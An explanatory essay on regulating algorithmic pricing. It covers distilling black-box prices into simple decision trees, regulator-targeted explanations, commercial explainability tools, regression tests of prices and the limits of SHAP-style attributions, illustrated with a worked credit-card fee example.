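An issuer could deploy the tree that best imitates its current prices, but it might lose revenue. If nine of ten customers would pay up to $10 for a product and the tenth would pay up to $60, a black box that knew this would charge each customer their maximum, which is $15 on average. A tree fitted to those prices that treated the ten as one group would charge everyone $15, sell to one person and take in $15. If it charged $10 instead, it would sell to all ten and take in $100.

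Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2020), in *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, therefore choose the tree's questions and prices by revenue. Their teacher is a black box that predicts f(x, p), the probability that a customer with characteristics x will buy at price p. They define the value of a group as

value = the maximum, over all prices p, of the sum of p × f(x, p) across the customers in the group.

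The program builds the tree by the usual greedy search, but at each step it keeps the question whose two groups have the largest total value. Everyone in a final group pays the price that maximises the group's value.

Biggs and colleagues tried this on two years of records from 2,500 households at a grocery retailer. Their three-layer tree for strawberries sorts shoppers into eight groups. Low-income families would pay $1.49, a single man with an income below $125,000 would pay $1.99, and an older shopper with children and a higher income would pay $2.99. With trees of a suitable depth, they estimate that revenue would be 67% higher than under the store's own prices for strawberries and 22% higher for milk. But no shopper saw the new prices. The estimates come from a second model that predicts who would have bought, and shoppers had bought strawberries on only about 3% of the recorded trips.

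The simulations are more convincing about how much simple pricing rules reduce earnings, because the researchers knew the true demand. In one simulation, trees with about five final groups earned an average of 3.37 per customer. The teacher's fully personalised prices earned 3.39, and the best possible prices would have earned 3.49.

Their theory offers shallow trees less support. It limits how much revenue the best tree can lose compared with ideal prices, and one part of that limit is proportional to 2^(−k/d), where k is the number of layers and d is the number of characteristics. Halving this part takes d extra layers, so with six characteristics, a three-layer tree would have to grow to nine layers and up to 512 prices.

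Airlines already price under constraints like these. According to Biggs and colleagues, airlines have to file their pricing rules with a company that distributes fares, and regulation forbids them to base prices on who the customer is. For first-class tickets at a large international airline, the teacher used 65 variables. The tree for each route had three or four layers and used six variables, including how early the passenger books and how many seats are left. The tree had higher predicted revenue than the airline's existing prices.

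### Rules that fit in a sentence

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) wants rules short enough for a sales assistant to say aloud. He studies which customers should get a discount, and discounting for only some customers is another way of charging people different prices. One of his example rules sends a promotion to anyone who lives in Chicago and has not bought anything for thirty days.

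Zhang's rules must be transparent, complete and conversational. A rule is transparent if people can easily follow its logic, and complete if it is the whole rule that the firm applies to everyone. It is conversational if it is short enough for everyday speech, which he takes to mean at most five clauses. A full three-layer tree has seven questions, which would be too many.

The program builds a rule by joining yes-or-no clauses with "and", "or" or "either but not both", and it can negate any clause. With 150 clauses and their negations, there are 3² × 300³ = 243 million possible three-clause rules. Zhang estimates that checking them all would take over three weeks, so he uses a greedy search, which adds one clause and connecting word at a time. It finds a ten-clause rule in about a minute.

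His data come from an electronics retailer that mailed a $10 coupon to a random half of 176,961 customers before December 2003. Because the mailing was random, Zhang can estimate the profit from any rule, including one that nobody has used. He adds up the profit from the customers whom the retailer happened to treat as the rule would have, then doubles it, because each customer had a 50% chance of being treated that way. Profit is 45% of sales, minus 37 cents for each letter. He develops the rules on 80% of the customers and tests them on the rest.

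| Rule for sending the coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Best black box, a deep neural network | $3.03 |
| Three-clause rule fitted to the data | $2.80 |
| Three-clause rule fitted to the black box | $2.59 |
| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The three-clause rule picks customers who either bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but did not spend heavily in spring, or spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion. It earns 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the black box. For rules with more than three clauses, the difference from the black box is no longer statistically significant.

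The rule nevertheless imitates the black box poorly. Each sends coupons to about 18% of customers, but only about a third of the customers chosen by one are also chosen by the other. They agree on 76% of all customers, compared with about 70% if each had chosen 18% independently at random. A reviewer would learn very little about the black box from this rule, but the retailer could adopt the rule and keep most of its profit.

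Zhang also warns firms against deriving a simple rule from a black box, since the rule then inherits the black box's mistakes. The 21-cent difference between the two three-clause rules supports him, but it may exaggerate the effect, because he fitted the direct rule to all the training data and split the same data between building the black box and fitting the other rule to it. Biggs and colleagues found a teacher model useful, but they needed a model to separate the effect of the price from the kind of customer who received it, because sellers had chosen the prices in their grocery and airline data. Neither result supports using a tree fitted only to imitate prices, which is what a transparency protocol produces.

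### How much the seller loses

Sending everyone a coupon earns $2.42. The black box adds 61 cents to that and the three-clause rule adds 38 cents, so the retailer loses 7.5% overall by using the rule, but more than a third of the gain from targeting. Zhang thinks his rule did well because customers in this trial responded to the coupon in fairly similar ways. He expects black boxes to have a larger advantage where responses vary more.

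That could be enough to make a firm ignore the law. Zhang calculates that a retailer with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month by giving up its black box. If it faces a 10% chance of a $20 million fine under European data protection law, the expected penalty is $2 million. This comparison counts only one month's loss. Over a year of monthly promotions, the retailer would lose $27.6 million, so even if it were certain to pay such a fine once a year, it would make more money by keeping the black box.

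These figures count only the firm's profit. Some of what a seller loses may be money it would have made from customers' mistakes, which a regulator has no reason to protect. But customers can lose too. When the card issuer switches to the tree on late payments, customers with neither characteristic pay $101 instead of $100 because the simpler rule can't set a separate price for them. Bar-Gill and Sunstein discuss both the costs and the benefits of forbidding personalisation in their reply to critics.

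### Trade secrets and gaming

A seller may object that competitors would copy a simple rule or that customers would game it. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) treat such objections as a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own, like a lawyer paid by the hour. They argue that firms that make decisions about people are to some degree agents of the public. A firm may want secrecy to protect a real secret or to hide a choice that benefits it at the public's expense, and outsiders can't easily tell which. They would therefore let others rebut a firm's claim that it needs secrecy instead of treating that claim as decisive.

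Cofone and Strandburg would presume that a firm has to disclose more if its system is less accurate for some groups, or errs much more often in one direction than the other, unless the firm can show otherwise. Prices aren't simply right or wrong, so a regulator applying this test to them would first need a benchmark, such as the cost of serving each customer.

They also reject the idea that a firm must disclose everything or nothing. A firm could publish its error rates and show its code only to regulators. An issuer that sets fees with a decision tree could likewise give the regulator the whole tree and tell each customer only the answers that led to their fee. Competitors would then learn less, but the rule would no longer be complete in Zhang's sense for the customer.

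A customer who starts paying on time to avoid the late-payment surcharge has become cheaper to serve, and Cofone and Strandburg do not count that as gaming. If the tree used savings, a customer might game it by moving money into a retirement account on the day of the application and taking it out afterwards. Rudin suspects that a system people can game in this way was badly designed.

### If the regulator runs the protocol

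The case against explanations made after the fact is much weaker if the seller doesn't supply them. A regulator with a copy of the algorithm can choose the method, the settings and the artificial customers herself, and can report every tree that fits about equally well. Her choices may still be arbitrary, but they don't favour the seller, which can't prepare for choices it doesn't know in advance.

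Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can query the algorithm no longer needs explanations, because she can test its decisions directly. That is true when she knows what to look for. If she suspects that the issuer charges for low savings, she can alter the savings entry and see whether the fee changes. But she would hardly think to test the hour when a customer filled in the form without some prompt, and a list of key variables can provide one even if it proves nothing. Their criticism also concerns explanations of single decisions, while a transparency protocol describes prices across the whole market.

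Even under the regulator's own protocol, the issuer still controls the algorithm. It can train several algorithms that earn about the same and deploy the one whose key variables look best. For the card fee, this could even help customers, because an issuer that switched to 100 + 20·L to get a clean list would actually stop charging for low savings. But in a larger algorithm, the list could change without the prices improving.

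### Simple rules can still rest on proxies

A reviewer who reads the strawberry tree sees at once that it treats single men as a separate group. Finding this in a black box might have taken her weeks, but in both cases the price depends on sex and marital status. Sex also appears in the first of the three rules that matched COMPAS. A ban on black boxes makes such variables visible, but the regulator still has to decide whether the seller may use them.

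Proxies are harder to spot. Suppose the issuer found that a customer's phone model predicted whether they had low savings in 99% of cases. It could charge owners of certain phones $20 and collect nearly the same money from nearly the same people as it would by charging for low savings. The rule would be short and would be the true reason for every fee. The reviewer would need the savings records to discover what the phone stands for, and the issuer could stop collecting those records once it had the rule.

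A simple pricing rule can also rely on complex inputs. A rule that charges $119 to anyone with a risk score above 600 has only one condition, but the score may come from a black box. Zhang excludes such rules because nobody can follow how the firm calculated the score. A law that required simple pricing rules would need the same exclusion, which would affect any lender that prices by credit score.

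Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate than explanations, but they knew of no research on simple models in cases where the firm and its examiner have opposing interests. Simple models may still be open to manipulation, because an issuer with thousands of nearly equally profitable decision trees can look for one that uses only variables that look acceptable. But the issuer would have to set prices with the tree it chose, so a reviewer could at least compare what customers with high and low savings actually pay.

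## Design the explanation for the regulator's purpose, or test the prices themselves

A regulator who suspects that prices depend on customers' savings can compare what customers with high and low savings pay, without explaining the algorithm. Some researchers would start with that comparison, or at least design the explanation to test the same suspicion. They think it is a mistake to ask for the top variables, the ones that account for most of the variation in prices, because most of that variation may be legitimate. If an insurer's prices depend mainly on the car and the driver's record, an accurate list of the top five variables could leave out the one the regulator has reason to worry about.

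Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, give this view a mathematical form and test it on credit records.

### A lender and a regulator with different aims

In their model, a lender builds a program that predicts whether applicants will repay. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between racial groups or more caution about a recession. She can't take in the whole program, so she sees a simple description of it: the coefficients from a linear regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. She chooses the variables and the values that the coefficients must take. The lender may then use any program, however complex, whose coefficients match those values.

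Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender's best response is

permitted score = (the regulator's formula for the chosen variables) + (the part of the lender's preferred score that those variables leave unexplained).

The regulator therefore controls what she describes, and the lender does as it likes with the rest. An "agnostic" description uses the variables that account for as much as possible of the lender's score. A "targeted" description uses the variables that best account for the difference between the lender's preferred score and the regulator's. In symbols, it picks the set of variables S that minimises

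the average of (f − f_P − a linear formula in S)²,

where f is the score the lender wants and f_P is the one the regulator wants. The proof that this choice is best for the regulator follows from the lender's response, since whatever part of the difference her variables fail to capture stays in the final score. If she objects to a gap between two groups, the variables to describe are simply those that best predict which group a person belongs to, even if they say little about repayment.

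The card fee shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the regulator wants a fee of 100 + 10·L, the issuer wants to stay as close as possible to its current fee of 100 + 10·S + 10·L, and the regulator's description of the current fee can use only one variable. Average fit doesn't favor either variable, because savings and late payments each account for 90% of the current fee's variance. But savings accounts for all of the variance in the 10·S difference between the two fees, while late payments account for only 64%, so the targeted description uses savings.

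Customers with low savings would pay $8 more on average than other customers under the fee she wants, because more of them pay late, but they pay $18 more under the issuer's fee. If she requires a gap of $8 and leaves the average fee at the level she wants, the closest fee the issuer can charge is exactly 100 + 10·L, which removes the savings surcharge even though she never saw the formula.

If the regulator had used late payments instead, she would have required a $10 gap between late payers and everyone else, and the issuer would have changed its pricing formula to 99 + 10·S + 2·L. It would have kept the whole savings surcharge and given up most of the legitimate surcharge for late payments. Nine in ten customers would have paid within a dollar of what she wanted. But someone with low savings and a clean record would have paid $109, while someone with normal savings and a late payment would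 have paid $101.

In the model, banning complex algorithms is better for the regulator only if a few variables describe the score she wants better than they describe her disagreement with the lender. For the card fee, a few variables describe both well, so a simple rule based on late payments would serve her equally well. If the legitimate part of the fee depended on two hundred measures of cost, a one-variable rule would lose most of that information, but the regulator could still use a description based on savings to remove the surcharge.

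Banning a variable can even create a conflict between a program's maker and its buyer. For example, a hospital might buy a screening program that the maker tuned to a different mix of patients. If the hospital and the maker agree on the risk for any given medical record, a flexible program suits them both. But if the hospital requires the maker to leave out heart conditions, the program has to adjust its other variables to compensate, and the best adjustment differs between the two sets of patients.

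### The test on credit card files

Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per person. The lender predicts default within two years using boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The files don't record race, so the researchers inferred minority status from names and addresses.

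In the first experiment, the lender wants accurate predictions. The regulator also wants accuracy, but she penalises the gap in average predicted repayment between majority and minority applicants. The agnostic and targeted descriptions each use five variables and have two in common. The agnostic description mostly covers missed payments and debt collection. The targeted one adds measures of how people use credit and how much they can get, such as their average card limit.

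The table shows results for the fifth of the files that the researchers had set aside for testing. The approval gap is calculated on the assumption that the lender accepts everyone with a predicted repayment probability of at least 85%.

| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Gap in predicted repayment (percentage points) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's complex model, unrestricted | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
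| Lender's five-variable formula | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Complex model, agnostic description | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted description | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Regulator's five-variable formula | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |
| Regulator's preferred complex model | −2.33 | 0.92 | 0.1077 |

The targeted description almost eliminates the approval gap, and the model remains more accurate than either simple formula. But the gap in predicted repayment matters more for pricing, because a lender can use the score to set interest rates and fees. The agnostic description already achieves nine-tenths of the improvement on that measure. The near-zero approval gap also depends on the 85% cut-off. At the same cut-off, the regulator's preferred model would approve minority applicants more often than others.

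The experiment is less convincing as a case against simple models, because the ones it uses are linear formulas with only five variables. A linear formula with all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, close to that of the boosted trees, though 518 coefficients are too many to take in at a glance. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, the same as the complex model with the targeted description. The overall pattern held when the researchers allowed ten or twenty variables, but they didn't try the carefully built simple models that Rudin recommends.

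The second experiment concerns a recession. The researchers added 50,000 people whom lenders had recently turned down for a card, and assumed that all of them would repay in good times and default in bad times. The lender gives bad times a weight of 20%, while the regulator cares only about them. The error in bad times was 0.1778 with the unrestricted model, 0.1564 with the agnostic description and 0.1555 with the targeted one. Targeting added little here because both descriptions pick up a history of credit trouble. It should help more when the regulator's concern has little to do with what the seller is predicting, as with a pricing algorithm that exploits customers' mistakes.

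Blattner and colleagues conclude that lender and regulator both prefer the constrained complex models to simple ones. In the recession experiment, however, the lender's preference depends on who designs the simple model. With the lender's own weights on good and bad times, its error is 0.131 under the targeted description, 0.142 under the regulator's simple formula, and 0.123 under a simple formula the lender chooses.

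The regulator in these experiments is also unusually well informed. She has the same data as the lender and trains her own preferred model to determine which coefficients to require. To do the same, a real agency would need the seller's customer records and staff who could build their own pricing algorithm.

### Where commercial explanation tools agree

Two of the same researchers helped FinRegLab, an American non-profit research organisation, evaluate explanation tools that lenders can buy. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) compared tools from seven companies with several open-source ones. They tested every tool on the same credit models and judged it separately on three tasks that lenders face under American rules: giving reasons for a refusal, finding the sources of racial disparities, and checking how a model behaves when conditions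 change.

For the first task, each tool named four variables to explain why the model refused each of 3,000 card applicants. The researchers then looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused one on those four variables. If the variables account for the refusal, the model should refuse the second applicant too. The researchers also changed the four variables in the refused applicant's favour and checked whether the model changed its decision. The table gives average results for the complex models.

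| How the tool chose four variables | Similar applicants approved | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by raw score | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

The best tools all ranked variables by their raw SHAP scores, putting those that most raised the predicted risk first. Tools that ignored the sign and ranked by size alone did worse. Their rankings can include variables that helped the applicant, which may be useful to an engineer but can't be reasons for a refusal. A small change in how a tool sorts the same scores can therefore make it unsuitable for a particular legal task.

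Even good tools often named different variables. On a logistic regression, a standard simple credit model, two tools using raw SHAP scores shared an average of 2.38 of their four variables. On the complex models, two such SHAP tools shared 1.79, and two LIME tools shared only 0.31.

Much of the disagreement among the best tools disappeared when the researchers grouped related variables, such as different measures of severe delinquency. With 14 groups, the raw SHAP tools agreed on 2.25 of four groups on the complex models. Agreement among the LIME tools rose from 0.31 to 1.51, but they became no more accurate, so some of the improvement must come from using broader categories. Grouping can also hide the legal question. If a report on the card fee put savings and late payments under "financial history", the two trees would agree perfectly and the reviewer would learn nothing about the suspicious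 surcharge.

The second task was to name the variables behind the gap between minority and other applicants. The best tools used both how strongly a variable was associated with minority status and how much the model relied on it, and they often agreed on at least five of ten variables. Tools that used only the association did poorly, as did tools that dropped one variable at a time.

Identifying these variables did little to remove the gap. When the researchers dropped the few variables that companies had identified as most important, disparities hardly changed and predictions became much less accurate. Automated methods that built the model with fairness as a goal did better. The card fee example suggests why. If the issuer loses access to savings data and refits its old fees using late payments alone, it will charge 101 + 18·L. Customers with low savings will still pay $14.40 more on average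 than others, compared with $18 before and $8 under the fee the regulator wants.

No tool was best at every task, which supports designing explanations for a purpose. But Blattner, Stark and colleagues could only compare the tools with each other and with simple benchmarks, because nobody knew the true causes of the models' decisions. They also had to hide the exact meaning of some variables from the companies, and their credit models had not been tested repeatedly, as lenders' own models are.

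### Testing the prices

Bar-Gill and his co-authors also propose a test that doesn't require an explanation. The regulator takes the prices that customers were charged and runs a regression:

price = a + b × (protected characteristic) + c × (controls) + what is left over.

The controls are characteristics that make two customers "similarly situated", such as their payment records. If the protected characteristic is sex, b is the difference in price between women and men with the same controls. The regulator then runs the same comparison on prices from before the seller adopted the algorithm, to see whether the difference has grown.

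*Regulating Algorithms*, by Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), distinguishes checks made before an algorithm is trained, after training but before use, and during use. Testing the prices themselves suits the last stage especially well, because a price is known as soon as the seller quotes it. A loan can take years to default, and Blattner, Nelson and Spiess point out that even then it is hard to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

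The comparison with earlier prices can show whether an algorithm has made matters better or worse. But if sales staff used to overcharge women by $5 and the algorithm overcharges them by $3, women are still paying too much. The mix of customers may also have changed in the meantime. If the old prices followed a written schedule, the regulator can avoid this problem by applying both the schedule and the algorithm to the same customers. She can't do that if the old prices were negotiated.

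### Which customers count as similar

Suppose half of the card issuer's customers are women, and 60% of women have low savings, compared with 40% of men. Men and women with the same savings are equally likely to have a late payment. The fee is still 100 + 10·S + 10·L, and the algorithm never receives sex. The result of the test depends on which variables it controls for.

| Controls | Estimated extra fee for women |
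|---|---|
| None | $3.60 |
| Late payments | $0.74 |
| Late payments and savings | $0 |

All three estimates are correct. The first includes the higher fees that women pay because more of them pay late, a difference the issuer can justify by cost. The second removes most of that difference and leaves the effect of the savings surcharge. The third compares women and men with the same savings, so it removes the effect of the surcharge, which the regulator is trying to detect. An issuer would argue that customers are similar only if their savings are similar too.

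The regulator should probably control only for what predicts the cost of serving a customer. In this example, savings don't help predict cost once the issuer knows about late payments, so she should use the second estimate. In practice, she would need the seller's cost records to establish this, and the seller could dispute her analysis. Bar-Gill and his co-authors acknowledge that similar customers are hard to define and cite Gillis and Spiess (2019), *Big Data and Discrimination*, which examines how discrimination law applies to automated credit pricing.

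### Correlation makes the estimate less certain

The regulator can also test for the savings surcharge directly by putting savings in place of the protected characteristic. The estimate is $10 if she controls for late payments and $18 if she doesn't. The $10 estimate relies on the 10% of customers who have exactly one of the two characteristics.

For two correlated characteristics, the variance of each coefficient is larger by a factor of

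1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is their correlation. At 0.8, the factor is 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The card fee has no other source of variation, so the regression would still recover it exactly, but real prices also vary for reasons that the regression leaves out. Suppose that this remaining variation has a standard deviation of $20 and the regulator has 1,000 customers. If savings and late payments were uncorrelated, the 95% margin of error for the savings surcharge would be about $2.50 either way. At a correlation of 0.8 it is $4.10, so she can still be confident that there is a surcharge. At 0.98 it is about $12.50, and she can't distinguish a $10 surcharge from none.

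Blattner, Nelson and Spiess report an extreme example. Two of their variables record whether the balance and the credit limit of a person's latest premium card are missing, and the two values are almost always missing together. Each variable has a correlation of 0.21 with minority status. When the researchers used both in a regression to predict minority status, one received a coefficient of −89.2 and the other +89.2, while no other variable had a coefficient larger than about 0.03. Anyone who read only one of the two large coefficients would badly misunderstand the data.

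With several controls, the loss of precision depends on how well they jointly predict the characteristic being tested. If they account for 95% of its variation, the variance of its coefficient is 20 times as large as it would be if they were unrelated to it. A regulator who adds every control that the seller suggests may therefore find no significant difference because her estimate has become too imprecise. She should report the margin of error so that nobody mistakes the result for evidence of fair prices.

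This problem is still easier to deal with than a tie between two trees, because the regression keeps both characteristics and more customers make the estimate more precise. At a correlation of 0.8, she needs 2.8 times as many customers to get the same precision as she would without correlation. If the seller has too few customers, she can use a copy of the algorithm to price invented customers whose savings and payment records are unrelated, although that tests what the algorithm would charge and not what people paid.

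### Harms that nobody named

Testing for a particular harm requires data about the people who suffer it. Sellers often don't record race, and inferring it from names and addresses introduces errors. If the regulator had to guess customers' sex and got 10% of women and 10% of men wrong at random, the measured gap would shrink from $3.60 to $2.88. Errors in inferring race from addresses are harder to correct because they aren't random, and the address may also affect the price.

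Customer files don't record ignorance or behavioural bias. To test for them, the regulator could survey a sample of cardholders about the charges they expect to pay, then check whether those who underestimate their charges pay higher fees than other customers with the same payment record. This would be slower and more expensive than running a transparency protocol, but it would measure the harm directly instead of inferring it from low savings.

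The regulator also has to know what to look for. Suppose the issuer adds $5 for customers who apply after midnight. If men and women apply after midnight equally often, a regression on sex will miss the surcharge, and so may a description that targets sex. This limitation is explicit in Blattner, Nelson and Spiess's model, where the lender follows its own preferences in everything the description leaves out. In such cases, a general list of key variables is still useful for suggesting what to check.

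## Whether there is a fact about which variables drive a price

A list of key variables has to be right if it is used to decide whether a seller is liable, though it can be partly wrong if it is only used to choose what to check. It can be right only if there is a fact about which variables drive a price. Bordt and colleagues doubt that there is such a fact when two explanations are both reasonable. A regulator who edits a savings entry to see whether the fee changes assumes that there is.

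People who disagree about which variables drive a price are partly talking about different things. "The card fee depends on savings" can mean that the algorithm uses the savings entry, that savings is among the most important entries, or that the issuer's pricing depends on savings whichever version of the algorithm is running. A reviewer can settle by experiment whether the algorithm uses savings, but she can't say how important savings is until someone chooses a measure and a population of customers. The issuer's pricing may have no lasting dependence on savings, because retraining can change which variables the algorithm uses.

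### Changing one entry at a time

An algorithm uses a variable if changing only that entry in the file changes the price for at least one customer. With a copy of the algorithm, the reviewer can look for such a customer. She takes someone with low savings and a late payment, whose fee is $120, changes the savings entry to normal and asks for a new price. Under 100 + 10·S + 10·L, the fee falls by $10, whereas under 100 + 20·L it would stay the same. The correlation that makes the two one-question trees fit equally well doesn't affect this test, because the reviewer sets the entries herself.

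A single customer whose fee changes with the savings entry proves that the algorithm uses savings. Proving that it never does is harder, since the surcharge might apply only to people she hasn't tried, and fifty yes-or-no characteristics allow about a quadrillion customers. But she can rule out a surcharge that affects many people. If changing the savings entry would alter the fee for at least one customer in 1,000, a random sample of 3,000 would include such a case 95% of the time. Testing all 300 columns of a customer file requires computing about 900,000 prices, which is practical with a copy of the algorithm. The test would cover the hour of the application even if she had no reason to suspect it.

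Some edits to a customer's data describe a customer who could not exist. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) gives an example from models that predict how a shipment will travel. A common test replaces an entry with its average, but 43 of the 47 entries in that study are yes-or-no, so the replacement can be a value such as 0.3 when a real shipment can only have 0 or 1. The study's second test draws the replacement at random from the training data, which keeps each entry possible.

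The combination of entries can still be unusual. Only one in twenty of the card issuer's customers has both normal savings and a late payment, and only one in 200 would if the correlation were 0.98. A price change for such a customer proves that the algorithm uses the edited entry, but this may never have affected a real customer's price. The reviewer can check by looking for real customers who resemble the edited one.

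Interactions can hide a variable from anyone who tests too few kinds of customer. If the issuer charges $20 only to people who have both low savings and a late payment, changing the savings entry of someone who always pays on time doesn't affect the fee. Testing a varied sample solves that problem, but duplicate entries are harder to handle. Suppose the file records savings both as a balance and as a band, and the algorithm adds the surcharge if either is low. The two entries agree for every real customer, so if a reviewer changes only one of a low saver's entries, the other still triggers the surcharge, and she would wrongly conclude that savings doesn't matter. She has to change both together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a related argument that explanation methods that score single variables fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that scoring whole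 groups can work.

Many entries can't sensibly change alone. Total debt is the sum of the separate balances, and age follows from date of birth. The seller may also calculate a risk score from savings before the pricing algorithm runs. A reviewer who edits savings but leaves the old score in place will miss any effect savings has through the score. She should enter the edited file at the start of the seller's process and let it recalculate everything that follows.

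This kind of access suits a regulator better than the public. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that letting people explore the effects of specific changes will eventually risk revealing the whole model. The law determines whether a regulator has a right to make the queries.

### What SHAP can miss at any sample size

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why direct tests can succeed where popular explanation methods fail. Its theorems cover methods with two properties. The variables' credits must add up to the gap between this customer's price and the average price, and when a price is the sum of several parts, each variable's credit must be the sum of its credits for those parts. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a neural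 network's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one. The theorems don't cover LIME or methods that report only the slope at the customer's own file.

Even a fee that depends only on income shows the difficulty. Suppose five income levels are equally common and the reviewer wants to explain the fee of a customer who earns $60,000.

| Income | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
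|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $100 | $105 | $100 |
| $40,000 | $110 | $120 | $115 |
| $60,000 | $115 | $115 | $115 |
| $80,000 | $120 | $110 | $115 |
| $100,000 | $105 | $100 | $105 |

The average fee is $110 under each schedule and this customer pays $115, so any method whose credits add up to the difference must give income a credit of $5. But if the customer's income rose to $80,000, the fee would go up by $5 under schedule A, go down by $5 under B and stay the same under C. Someone who sees only the credit has to give the same answer for all three. If they take a credit of $5 to mean that the fee rises with income, they are right about A and wrong about B and C. Answering that the fee falls or stays the same would also be right for only one schedule. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in this sense, such methods can do no better than random guessing about how a model behaves.

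The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include bends like these, and neural networks are easily flexible enough. SHAP doesn't always mislead, though. For the card fee, the Shapley calculation that breaks correlations does distinguish an issuer that charges for savings from one that doesn't. But a reviewer can rely on that only if she knows the algorithm is about as simple as the card fee, in which case she hardly needs SHAP.

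The reviewer would learn more by pricing the same customer with an income of $80,000 than by pricing more artificial customers, because the $5 credit is exact and contains no sampling noise. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend direct queries like the first. They argue that once someone has defined the task, evaluating the model many times can outperform more elaborate methods. They also calculate how many evaluations a direct test needs, with an example that uses 20,000. That number grows exponentially with the number of variables that have to change together, so a reviewer can learn how the fee responds to savings and late payments but not how it behaves over every combination of 300 entries. Their result is among the best support for designing the test around the regulator's purpose.

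### Importance needs a measure and a population

A learned program with hundreds of inputs will probably respond at least slightly to most of them. The reviewer could easily find that the algorithm uses 250 variables, and she will then want to know which matter most. Suppose the card issuer also adds $50 for the 2% of customers who apply after midnight, and that these customers are otherwise like everyone else.

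| Measure | Low savings | Application after midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fee for a customer it applies to | $10 | $50 |
| Average revenue per customer | $5 | $1 |
| Variance in fees from this surcharge alone | 25 | 49 |

Low savings matters more for revenue, while the hour matters more by the other two measures. Among customers who all apply at night, the midnight surcharge would create no variance. The reviewer can calculate all these figures from direct tests, so each is a fact about the algorithm, but there is no further fact about which variable is really more important. Bordt and colleagues are right about this, as are those who say the methods answer different questions. There can still be a fact about whether the algorithm charges for low savings, and how much.

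A variable's rank can also be a poor guide to how much the output moves when that variable changes. Spieker and colleagues edited one input at a time in their near-equal models and compared the results with SHAP and LIME. For house prices, changing the top-ranked variable moved the output more than changing the bottom-ranked one in 94% of cases. For wine quality, where the inputs are correlated chemical measurements, the figure was only 74% for SHAP and 80% for LIME. On average, 26% to 33% of the variables that the methods had scored as nearly irrelevant still noticeably changed the output or the explanation. They used only 50 test cases for each dataset, and they warn that their edits may have created unrealistic inputs. Still, a regulator who can test a suspicious characteristic directly should not clear it just because it ranks low.

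### The same fees from different variables

Suppose the issuer retrains its algorithm every year and the versions below follow one another.

| Customer | Share | 100 + 20·S | 100 + 10·S + 10·L | 100 + 20·L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low savings and late payment | 45% | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Neither | 45% | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Low savings only | 5% | $120 | $110 | $100 |
| Late payment only | 5% | $100 | $110 | $120 |

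The fee stays the same from year to year for 90% of customers, and the average is always $110, so the issuer may not notice the change. But if a reviewer edits the savings entry, the fee changes by $20 in the first year, $10 in the second and not at all in the third. Under the formula 100 + a·S + (20 − a)·L, each of those 90% of customers would pay the same fee whatever the value of a.

How much the savings surcharge varies between versions depends on the seller's records. Suppose the issuer fits a linear formula to 10,000 past customers and the best value for each of the two surcharges is $10. Suppose also that the amount the formula predicts varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $100. If the issuer refitted the formula to fresh records each time, 95% of versions would have a savings surcharge within about $6.50 of $10. The sum of the two surcharges would vary less,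 staying within about $4.10 of $20, because how to divide that sum can be estimated only from the few customers with exactly one of the two characteristics.

With a million past customers, the savings surcharge would stay within 65 cents of $10. More data therefore helps, but only if it comes from more real customers, not from a larger pseudo-sample.

*Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) distinguishes a single model, which gives each person one score, from the training process, which can produce models that score the same person differently. A query can prove that a particular version charges for low savings. The claim that the issuer charges for low savings is false if it refers to every version in the table, because one of them ignores savings. But in every version, customers with both characteristics pay $20 more than customers with neither, so the issuer's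 pricing consistently depends on the pair.

### Evidence from retrained models

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022), Brunet, Anderson and Zemel measured how much explanations change when a lender or insurer swaps one good model for another. They used three public datasets, on missed credit card payments, serious delinquency and car insurance claims. For each, they trained 100 copies of their best model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They also trained 1,224 models of several kinds and kept the best 36 as alternatives. They then explained the predictions for 1,000 people, using the same samples for every model so that noise in the explanation method could not create differences.

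The table shows how often KernelSHAP explanations for the same applicant conflicted between two models from the same group. A change of direction means that a variable in either model's top five counted against the applicant under one model and in their favour under the other.

| Dataset | Different top three, reseeded copies | Different top three, rivals | Change of direction, reseeded copies | Change of direction, rivals |
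|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Serious delinquency | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 1% | 24% |

The measure for the top three is strict, since a single different variable or direction counts as a conflict. The changes of direction are harder to dismiss, but they were much rarer when only the seed changed. Brunet and colleagues also found that models that agreed on a person's predicted risk did not reliably agree on the explanation.

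They prove that even in a linear model, the range of coefficients that fit about equally well widens as two variables become more correlated. This weakens a possible argument for simple pricing rules, because a simple rule could switch from savings to late payments at its next update, just as a black box could. The simple rule still has the advantage that a reviewer would see the switch as soon as she read the rule.

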